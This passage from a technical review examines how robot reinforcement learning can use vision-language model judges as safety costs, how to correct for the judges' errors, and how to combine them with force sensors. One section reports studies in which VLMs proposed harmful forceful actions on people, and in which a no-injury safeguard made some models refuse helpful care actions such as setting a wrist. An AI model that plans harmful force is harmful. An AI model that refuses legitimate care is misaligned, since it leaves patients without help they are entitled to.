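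Small errors in the rates also have large effects, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.27, the true rate in the example is 0.09 instead of 0.21, which puts the robot just within budget rather than well over it. The rates may also be hard to measure. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried a method that needed the share of wrong VLM labels and found it ineffective, probably because that share was hard to estimate.

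Training makes this worse because it changes the scenes the judge scores. At first the robot carries the mug straight over the laptop, a violation that is easy to recognise. As the robot learns to avoid penalties, more of the remaining violations are ones the judge misses. Suppose recall falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while the true rate rises to 0.40. The judge now flags 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.22 = 25% of steps. With the old recall, the formula estimates the true rate at 0.08, so the robot appears to be within its budget of 0.10 when 40% of its steps are unsafe.

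Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the error rates of one judge, Mistral Large, when it graded biology answers from two language models. The gap between the judge's recall and false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using a single model's error rates for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A judge's error rates could also differ between two versions of a robot policy, so a developer could conclude that training had made the robot safer when it had made it less safe.

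A low flagged rate is not reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that reviewed customer transactions and caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concluded that a flagged rate of zero from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true failure rate.

### Three VLMs on 34,912 robot frames

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a VLM's doubt is informative. The study tested small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision (7–8 billion parameters), with no training on the task, on recordings of mobile robots in offices, other indoor spaces and outdoor crowds. Each model had to label the current moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

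The correct labels came from sensors. In one set of recordings, a frame was unsafe if the laser scanner measured an obstacle closer than 35 cm, and potentially unsafe if the obstacle was 35 to 80 cm away. Only 1,419 of the 34,912 frames were unsafe. The tests used between 2 and 32 recent camera frames, and each was run with and without odometry (the robot's own motion) and LiDAR (laser distance) readings, for a total of 96 configurations.

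None of the models recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. Qwen had the highest accuracy, at 72–73% from camera images alone, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. The table shows Qwen's results with 32 frames.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Camera only | With odometry and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| Recall, potentially unsafe frames | 30.9% | 50.4% |
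| Recall, unsafe frames | 0% | At most 1.1% |

The recall figures count only exact label matches, so an unsafe frame that a model labeled "potentially unsafe" counted as a miss. A training cost that penalized both labels might catch more unsafe frames.

Adding the extra sensor readings to the camera images made a significant difference in 15 of 96 comparisons of accuracy or Macro-F1. The readings helped in seven of those, all with InternVL, and the camera alone did better in the other eight. The prompt included obstacle distances but not the thresholds used to label the frames. In the laser-labelled recordings, the researchers defined unsafe frames by comparing the distance with 35 cm, so a simple rule making the same comparison would have found all of them.

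A pessimistic cost rises when the judge is unsure, so it relies on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. Qwen tended to fit this pattern, with a correlation of 0.29–0.35 between confidence and correctness when it used camera images alone. The correlation was usually weaker for LLaVA. In every camera-only setting with a reported correlation, InternVL tended to be more confident when it was wrong, and with 26 or more frames the correlation was about −0.5. A margin for doubt would have raised the cost mainly on frames that InternVL had labelled correctly.

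The models ranked in the same order on calibration, with Qwen best and InternVL worst. But Qwen's stated confidence may still be too inaccurate to use as a cost. Because most frames were safe, a model's confidence can be informative overall even if the model is confidently wrong about the rare dangerous frames.

InternVL nevertheless gave the most early warnings. Farooq and colleagues counted each "potentially unsafe" label as a warning and checked its timing against 86 unsafe events. They considered a warning useful if it came within the five seconds before the last moment when there was still time to react and brake.

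| Configuration | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames, camera only | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames, camera only | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames, with sensors | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames, with sensors | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

Two of these configurations gave some warning before 98% of the events, but the best rate of useful warnings was 22%. The 98% figure is easy to overrate because a monitor that warned constantly would also warn before every event. InternVL with six camera frames had an overall accuracy of 54%, well below the accuracy of always answering "safe". Larger and newer models may do better, but a developer should check that a judge's uncertainty predicts its errors before penalizing a robot for it.

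### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction uses known examples to choose a threshold that limits one type of error, without relying on the judge's stated confidence. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit missed hazards. A person watches a robot and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe, and the system warns when a later state is close enough to one of those stopping points.

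The same principle applies to a judge's danger scores. Suppose a developer has 25 independent unsafe examples and accepts a miss rate of 20%. The developer sorts the examples by score and sets the threshold at the 21st highest, because (25 + 1) × 0.8 rounds up to 21. If the next unsafe case comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of missing it is at most 20%. The lowest miss rate that N examples can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), which is 3.8% for 25 examples, and guaranteeing 1% requires 99 examples.

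Feldman and colleagues tested their warning system on a simulated quadcopter that wasn't given the obstacles' locations and crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. With the system, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision, though warnings were frequent.

The guarantee doesn't improve a poor judge. If safe and unsafe frames get similar scores, a threshold that catches 80% of the unsafe frames also flags about 80% of the safe ones, and the false-alarm floor rises to 0.8. *SAFE* calibrates on successful attempts instead, which limits false alarms but not misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets limits on both false alarms and late or missed warnings, and abstains if no threshold meets both. This design is safer for a training cost because it reveals that the judge isn't good enough before the multiplier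 starts to grow.

These guarantees weaken when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists sensor drift, worn hardware and changes in operator behaviour as reasons to recalibrate. Training changes the conditions deliberately, because each new policy visits different states. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that standard conformal guarantees don't directly apply in this case. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) proposes limiting how far a new policy departs from a reference policy known to be safe. This keeps the robot near situations where the calibration still holds, but also limits how much its behaviour can change.

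### Letting checked steps set the multiplier

Instead of relying on old error rates, a developer can check a small random sample of steps from the current policy. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the sample with the judge's verdicts on all the steps:

true rate ≈ unsafe share of checked steps + w × (flagged rate of all steps − flagged rate of checked steps)

The weight w depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the checked labels. Suppose a person checks 200 steps and finds 21% unsafe. The judge flagged 32% of those steps but only 30% of all steps, so the sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe steps. With w = 0.3, the estimated share of unsafe steps becomes 0.21 + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.32) = 0.204.

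If a judge has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22, adding its verdicts to the 200 checked labels only reduces the margin of error from about 5.6 percentage points to 5.3. A better judge would reduce it more. In Fiedler's simulations, this method of combining labels and verdicts remained fairly reliable when error rates differed between models, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates could do worse than the raw verdicts.

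A multiplier needs only an average, so checked labels can set it while the judge supplies the cost of each step. Shmueli and Shperberg separate the two roles in a similar way. Their agents practise in a learned simulator that predicts the cost of each step, but the multiplier depends on the cost measured in real episodes, so multiplying every predicted cost by the same factor would not affect the constraint. In contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies the constraint to a learned cost.

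This division would remove the false-alarm floor. If the checked steps contain no violations, the multiplier falls to zero, and the judge's false alarms stop affecting the robot. The division can't make up for a judge that misses a hazard completely. In that case, the checked labels would push the multiplier up, but the judge's costs wouldn't show the robot which steps to avoid.

The people who check the steps also have to be consistent. *TraCeS* (2025), which learns step-by-step costs from labels on longer stretches of behaviour, warns that operators may become stricter over time. If they do, the measured rate could rise even though the robot hasn't changed.

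### Asking a person or taking another look

Doubt can also be a reason to gather information. Derner shows that asking a question is worthwhile when the cost of asking, plus the expected cost of the decision that follows, is lower than the expected cost of acting or refusing now.

Suppose the mug example has similar costs: 20 for carrying a full mug over the laptop, 4 for refusing to deliver an empty one, and 1 for asking a question, which always gets a correct answer. If the chance of water is 60%, the expected cost is 12 for carrying the mug across, 1.6 for refusing and 1 for asking. Asking is best when that chance is between 5% and 75%. If a question costs 2, the range shrinks to 10–50%, and the robot should refuse at 60%.

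In Derner's tests on household instructions, this approach had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57–0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an unguarded agent. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the test sets, though the true rate could still be about 2%. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, not a moving robot. Asking questions also becomes impractical during training. SafeVLA trained for at least 15 million steps, so a judge unsure about 1% of them would generate at least 150,000 questions.

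During operation, *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty in a VLA's outputs to predict when the VLA needs help. The predictions were most reliable with detailed labels of when help was needed.

Slowing the robot down can sometimes resolve the judge's uncertainty. Farooq and colleagues suggest using both confidence and warning time to decide whether a robot should slow down or stop, but they didn't test this on a moving robot. At half the speed, the robot needs half the braking time and has a quarter of the kinetic energy in an impact. The judge also gets twice as many frames per metre. More frames help if the uncertainty comes from noise or a blocked view, but a biased judge will repeat its mistake.

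The robot should slow down before it reaches the laptop, because pausing above the keyboard prolongs the danger. A force sensor in the wrist may also provide better evidence than another image. An empty mug weighs perhaps half as much as a full one, so the sensor can show whether the mug is full as soon as the robot lifts it.

### When doubt should lower the cost

Some systems give an unsure judge less influence. *MARVL* (2026), which uses a VLM to reward a robot arm for progress, found that irrelevant actions earned small but steady scores. It measures this background level over the first 10,000 steps and then pushes any score below a chosen threshold towards zero. VLM-Safe-RL similarly uses a confidence weight to shrink a reward bonus when the judge is unsure.

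A confidence filter that shrinks an unsure judge's reward to zero keeps the robot from getting credit for progress it may not have made. A developer who applies the same filter to a cost would make the robot less cautious, because it could then carry a mug over a laptop without penalty whenever the camera can't see inside the mug.

### Matching the response to the hazard

Discounting an unsure judge's cost is reasonable if a sensor measures the same hazard before it does serious harm. Otherwise the choice depends on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. The table's recommendations follow from the arguments above, and no experiment has compared them.

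| Hazard | Harm | Does a sensor cover it? | Response to an unsure judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elbow leans on the shelf | Minor, reversible | Yes, if the arm estimates contact forces | Discount the judge and charge for the measured force |
| The robot leaves a mug where it doesn't belong | Minor, reversible | No | Charge the average verdict without a margin, and correct the multiplier with checked labels |
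| The mug approaches the wine glass | Moderate, irreversible | Only once they touch | Slow down and take another look |
| A mug that may be full approaches the laptop | Serious, irreversible | Only indirectly, through the mug's weight | Weigh the mug; if doubt remains, go around or ask |
| The robot carries a knife towards a person | Severe, irreversible | Too late | Stop or ask, with a threshold set for a very low miss rate |

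A permanent margin in the training cost is suitable only when the harm is serious and irreversible, no sensor responds in time, and the robot has a safe alternative such as a detour. The judge's uncertainty must also predict its errors, and its false alarms, including those the margin adds, must not use up the cost budget. For the knife, a needless stop takes a few seconds, so the developer can accept many false alarms during operation. But penalizing the same alarms in training could teach the robot never to pick up a knife.

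## Which signal should win when they conflict

The judge may rate the elbow's contact with the shelf as harmless while the sensor measures 30 newtons, above the limit of 20. The developer needs a rule for such conflicts, which determines whether the step has a cost in training or whether the arm stops on a working robot. Most published systems resolve them on the working robot, with a filter that changes unsafe commands, so they provide only indirect evidence about training costs. None of the studies below compares the possible rules on the same robot.

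Four situations can test any rule for resolving these conflicts.

| Situation | Judge | Force sensor | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop: a full mug passes above it and touches nothing | Unsafe | No violation | Penalise |
| Knock: the elbow hits the shelf at 60 newtons, out of the camera's view | Safe | Over the limit | Penalise |
| Lid: the robot presses a lid onto the mug, which takes 30 newtons | Safe | Over the limit | Allow |
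| Near miss: the mug passes the wine glass at a safe distance | Unsafe | No violation | Allow |

The laptop and the near miss produce the same pair of verdicts but need opposite outcomes. The same is true of the knock and the lid. A fixed rule that uses only the two verdicts therefore gets exactly two of the four cases right.

| Rule | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor always wins | Knock, near miss | Laptop, lid |
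| The judge always wins | Laptop, lid | Knock, near miss |
| Either can stop the robot | Laptop, knock | Lid, near miss |
| Both must agree to stop it | Lid, near miss | Laptop, knock |

If a missed harm is much worse than a needless stop, the third rule is the best of these, because both of its mistakes are needless stops. To do better, the developer needs more information, such as what the judge was asked, how reliable each signal is, or how much force the task requires.

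### Measured limits that the judge can't override

Zhang and colleagues' survey of contact-rich tasks lists three requirements for force safety: reliable sensing, controllers that prioritize regulating force, and mechanisms that enforce hard limits while the robot runs. They recommend translating any safety rule a person states in words into a formal limit on force or position, and enforcing it in the same layer as the hard limits. They warn that current foundation models still misjudge forces, regions and tolerances in complex contact.

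Speed is another reason to let measured limits win on a working robot. In SafeVLA-Bench's tabletop tasks, a force violation typically lasted 0.05 seconds, while the small VLM that Chen and Chandra used took 0.7 seconds to reply, so a typical violation would be over before the judge had assessed it. The delay matters less in training, where the judge can score recorded frames afterwards.

"Measured limits always win" can mean two things. The first is that the judge can't override a measured violation, which protects the robot when the judge can't see its elbow. The second is that the judge's costs don't count when the sensors register nothing, which would let the robot carry water over the laptop. The survey supports only the first meaning, since it adds rules stated in words to the safety layer.

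### Letting either signal stop the robot

Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a safety controller that lets either kind of constraint stop a wheeled robot. The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture. A person can then add a rule in words, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and depth readings place it on the map. The system adds it to the positions that the robot must not enter:

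new forbidden set = old forbidden set ∪ detected area

The system then calculates every state from which no steering could keep the robot out of the forbidden set. The robot's ordinary planner is in control outside that region, and the safety controller takes over at its edge, whether the danger is a wall or a taped-off floor.

They compared four versions of the system in two simulated homes, where the robot had to avoid a workout area in one and an expensive rug in the other. Only the full system satisfied both the physical and the spoken constraints. The versions without language drove across the protected areas. A planner that knew about those areas but had no safety controller collided in one home and drove over the rug in the other. On a real robot, the full system took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a planner that cut through the taped-off zone. These results show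 that the mechanism can work, but they cover too few scenes to show how often it fails.

The main weakness is false alarms. When the person described the workout area as an "exercise station", the model marked about four times the true area. The update only adds areas, so a mistaken detection would stay on the map for the rest of the run. In one test, the controller also needed 3 seconds to take in a new rule, and when the instruction came too late, the robot couldn't avoid the area completely.

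Separate budgets apply the same rule in training, because either signal can penalise the robot even if the other reports nothing.

### Tightening a limit but never loosening it

A more restrictive rule lets the judge lower a physical limit but not raise it:

final limit = min(fixed limit, judge's limit)

Chen and Chandra's filter follows this rule while the VLM's reply is recent, because it uses the lower of the VLM's value and a cap based on measured distance. With a fixed force limit of 20 newtons, the rule would set the limit at 5 newtons if the judge proposed 5 for the wine glass, and at 20 if it proposed 50 for the shelf. A 25-newton knock would still incur a cost even if the judge mistook the glass for sturdy plastic.

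This rule makes the lid impossible to close, because pressing it on takes 30 newtons. The developer could raise the fixed limit to 50 newtons, but then the 25-newton knock on the misidentified glass would have no cost. The fixed limit has to be high enough for the most forceful task and low enough for the most fragile object that the judge might fail to recognise. In DamageSim, the wine glass starts to take damage at 15 newtons, so no single limit works for both the glass and the lid.

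The rule doesn't help with the laptop either, because a force limit, however low, has no effect on a mug that touches nothing. The judge has to be able to add a new constraint, as in the system by Santos and colleagues.

### Ranking the costs

The developer can also rank the costs, so that a lower-ranked cost counts only once the higher-ranked ones are within their limits. Rulebooks, a framework developed for self-driving cars, formalize this kind of ranking. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) assumes that a robot will sometimes have to break a rule for a greater cause, so the designer should specify which rule to break.

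One rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or they can be incomparable. For example, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks avoiding a collision above using turn signals correctly, but treats the safety of property and the safety of animals as incomparable. A weighted sum is the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

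Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule a threshold and a way of measuring risk, such as the average or the worst case. A policy's excess on a rule is

excess = max(0, risk − threshold)

The method keeps the policies with the smallest excess over the top rule's threshold, then chooses among them by the second rule, and so on. Once a risk is within its threshold, lowering it further brings no benefit.

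The three policies that met the summed budget of 10 show the difference. Their thresholds here are 2 steps of excess force and 8 steps above the laptop.

| Policy | Excess on force | Excess above the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the laptop, elbow mostly clear | 0 | 0 |
| Goes round the laptop, elbow on the shelf | 6 | 0 |
| Lingers above the laptop, elbow clear | 0 | 2 |

The first policy is best under any ranking. The second best is lingering above the laptop if force ranks above the laptop rule, or pressing on the shelf if the laptop rule ranks higher. The robot cannot trade one harm for the other at a fixed rate in either case.

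The task also needs a rank. In the kitchen with only two routes, crossing the laptop had a semantic cost of 6 and squeezing past the shelf had a physical cost of 4, against budgets of 3 and 1. If delivery ranks last, the robot leaves the mug where it is, because that breaks neither safety rule. If delivery ranks between force and the laptop rule, the robot delivers every mug and breaks the laptop rule as little as it can. If the force rule limits the average cost, the robot takes the shelf route a quarter of the time, which uses up the force budget and leaves an average semantic cost of 4.5. If the force rule limits the worst case, the robot always crosses the laptop.

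A strict ranking lets a small difference in the higher-ranked cost override a large difference in the lower-ranked one. If force ranks first, a policy that presses on the shelf for 2.1 steps and never crosses the laptop ranks below one that presses for 2 steps and holds water over the laptop for 100. If a fallible judge ranks first and its false alarms alone exceed the threshold, training targets those alarms before it targets force at all. But for some hazards, the judge's cost should not rank low just because the judge is unreliable. A knife moving towards a person is more serious than a scratched shelf, even if the sensor measures the scratch more reliably. The ranking should reflect how serious each harm is, and the developer has to deal with the signal's reliability separately.

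Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a synthetic problem and a simulated motorway merge. The algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and discards the boxes that can't contain the best policy. It requires a known bound on how fast each risk changes as the policy's settings change. A VLA has far too many parameters to search this way, and a small change in a movement can turn no contact into a hard impact. A developer could keep the ranking but would need a different training method.

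### A guardrail with hard and soft risk

Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, applied a ranking to individual actions. Their guardrail checks each action that an existing policy proposes. It uses a network with two outputs, or heads: one estimates the risk of a collision, and the other estimates a soft cost based on how close the robot is to an obstacle and whether it is heading towards it. The guardrail works in this order:

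1. If the robot isn't moving towards the nearest obstacle, it executes the proposed action.
2. If the obstacle is very close and the collision risk is high, a recovery policy takes over.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a similar but safer action if the collision risk is high, if a moderate collision risk comes with a high soft cost, or if two estimates of the collision risk disagree.
4. It accepts the safer action only if that action lowers the collision risk by a set margin.

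The soft cost helps choose between corrections, but no reduction in soft cost can justify a higher collision risk.

In a simulated reaching task with a Franka Panda arm, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 70% to zero over 100 episodes, and the robot still completed every task. In another simulated task, in which an arm had to move an object past a wall, collision-free attempts rose from 9 to 130 out of 150. In a medium-sized maze, the collision rate was 62% without the guardrail, 46% with corrections alone, 42% with the recovery policy alone and 31% with both.

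These are large improvements, but both heads learned from distances and motion, so the tests provide little evidence about a semantic judge. Under the published decision rules, this design would fail the laptop test if a judge supplied the soft cost. A high soft cost can't start a search unless there is some collision risk, and moving the mug away from the laptop wouldn't lower that risk enough to pass the last step. In a rulebook, by contrast, the laptop rule takes effect as soon as force is within its threshold.

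### Weighting the signals by reliability

Bayes' rule offers a way to combine the signals when both answer the same question, such as whether the robot has hit something. For a worked example, assume that contact occurs at 5% of steps. The sensor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The judge has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 22%. If their errors are independent,

odds of contact = prior odds × sensor's ratio × judge's ratio

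Each ratio is the probability of that signal's verdict if there was contact, divided by its probability if there wasn't. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95.

| | Knock | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Contact: 0.95/0.01 = 95 | No contact: 0.05/0.99 = 0.051 |
| Judge | No contact: 0.40/0.78 = 0.51 | Contact: 0.60/0.22 = 2.7 |
| Odds of contact | 2.6 | 0.007 |
| Probability of contact | 72% | 0.7% |

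The sensor outweighs the judge in both cases because its readings are much more informative. A developer could use these probabilities as the cost, which would give the knock a cost of 0.72 and the near miss a cost close to zero.

The calculation depends on accurate error rates. In the knock, the judge's "safe" verdict lowers the probability from 83% to 72%. But the elbow was out of view, so the judge would probably have given that verdict anyway, and 83% is the better estimate. The calculation needs separate judge error rates for visible and hidden contact. If the judge also receives the force reading, multiplying the ratios counts that reading twice.

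A broken sensor changes the answer more. A sensor stuck at zero gives the same reading with or without contact, so its likelihood ratio should be 1. The judge's alarm then raises the probability of contact from 5% to 13%, whereas a developer who still trusted the sensor would estimate 0.7%.

Bayes' rule doesn't resolve the laptop or lid cases. When the mug passes over the laptop, the probability of contact is tiny, but the judge's warning was about a possible spill. The sensor doesn't measure that risk, so its reading isn't a reason to discount the warning. With the lid, both signals may indicate that the robot is pressing hard, which leaves open whether it should.

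### When the task needs force

A robot that cares for people faces a much harder version of the lid problem, because it may have to press on someone's body. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) asked three VLMs to plan forceful actions on a person. Some were helpful, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and others were harmful. They then repeated the requests with an instruction not to injure anyone. The table shows how often the models proposed using force.

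| Type of plan | Harmful, no safeguard | Harmful, with safeguard | Helpful, no safeguard | Helpful, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or twist | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38% |
| Grip | 67% | 1.7% | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard reduced both harmful and helpful actions, but its effect varied widely between models. In the grip tests, GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful plans, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost all of them. The three models averaged only 1.7% on harmful grips, so GPT-4.1 Mini must have refused nearly all of those. A judge can therefore sometimes distinguish harmful actions from helpful ones, and newer models may do so more reliably.

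Xie and colleagues deliberately used a simple safeguard and counted only whether a model proposed enough force, not whether the force was right for the task. Their results still show why a force limit can't settle this conflict. Setting a wrist may take about as much force as injuring one, so a limit low enough to prevent the injury could also prevent the treatment. Only a signal that accounts for the purpose of the force can distinguish the two, and a cautious judge may still block both.

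### Dividing authority by question

Another proposal gives each signal authority over different questions. Sensor readings determine whether contact occurred and how strong it was, while the judge's output is used to decide whether that contact matters and to cover hazards that no sensor measures.

In *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers*, Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy trained a similar policy to pull a box from under a stack on a cluttered table. A VLM judges from one image which contacts are acceptable, such as pushing aside a soft loofah, and which are not, such as hitting something fragile. They trained the policy in simulation with many combinations of these constraints, so it can follow the VLM's choices in a new scene without retraining. It completed the task safely more often than the methods they compared it with, and it ran on a real Franka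 arm.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way in AEGIS, a safety layer for existing VLAs. A VLM reads the instruction and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Depth cameras locate that object, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper from hitting it. Without the VLM, the barrier function might treat the object the robot has to pick up as an obstacle.

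In 1,600 simulated episodes, AEGIS raised the share without a collision from 17% to 69% and the success rate from 58% to 68%. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that the VLA rarely saw in training. Their proof that the gripper can't hit the obstacle holds only if the system identifies and locates the obstacle correctly. Many of the remaining collisions came from errors in those steps, and others involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

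Dividing authority handles most of the four situations:

- **Laptop:** The judge assigns a cost because no sensor measures the risk of a spill.
- **Knock:** The sensor establishes the force. Nobody has given permission for it, so the ordinary limit applies.
- **Lid:** The judge permits up to 40 newtons on the lid, so pressing with 30 has no cost.
- **Near miss:** If the judge reports contact, the sensor overrules it. If the judge reports a dangerous approach, the sensor can't refute that, and the false alarm stands.

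The lid example works only because the judge can loosen a limit. That brings back the danger that the robot will break a misidentified wine glass without incurring a cost. A fixed ceiling, such as 50 newtons, would limit the damage but wouldn't keep the glass from breaking. For familiar tasks, people could set the permissions in advance, as Fan and colleagues did with their task tags.

Each permission should also specify the object, the direction of the force and the stage of the task. If the judge permits 40 newtons anywhere while the robot closes the lid, the elbow can press on the shelf at the same time without a cost. To apply these limits, the robot has to estimate where each force acts, which a single wrist sensor can't do for the whole arm.

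Sensor faults are a further weakness, because a dead force sensor would overrule every correct report of contact. The developer can check for this during the task, since a wrist sensor should register about 6 newtons when the robot lifts a full mug. If it reads zero while the cameras show the mug in the air, the robot should ignore the sensor and stop when the judge raises an alarm.

Some hazards can't be handled by assigning each question to one signal. Zhu, Wang and Shang (2026), in *Semantic–Physical Sensor Fusion for Safe Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Dual-Arm Rehabilitation*, describe two such hazards for a robot that moves patients' legs. A high force reading may come from the leg's weight rather than the patient's resistance. On camera, a reclining patient can look like one who has fallen, because the trunk is horizontal in both cases. Their system turns force, posture and facial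 expression into short labels, such as "impact" or "lying down", and a small language model chooses a response based on all the labels together. It was right 98.5% of the time on their test set, though some of the training data was synthetic.

This approach can resolve ambiguities that neither signal resolves alone, but it relies on one model to interpret both. Each decision takes about 0.22 seconds, which is longer than a typical force violation lasts in the tabletop tasks, so a separate force limit still has to act before the model decides.

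Zhu and colleagues also discard any label that no sensor has updated for 5 seconds. That may suit slow leg exercises, but a mug moving at 20 centimetres per second travels a metre in that time. When the mug robot's permission to press on the lid expires, the ordinary limit should return. But a warning about the laptop should stay in force until a new image shows that the mug is clear of it.
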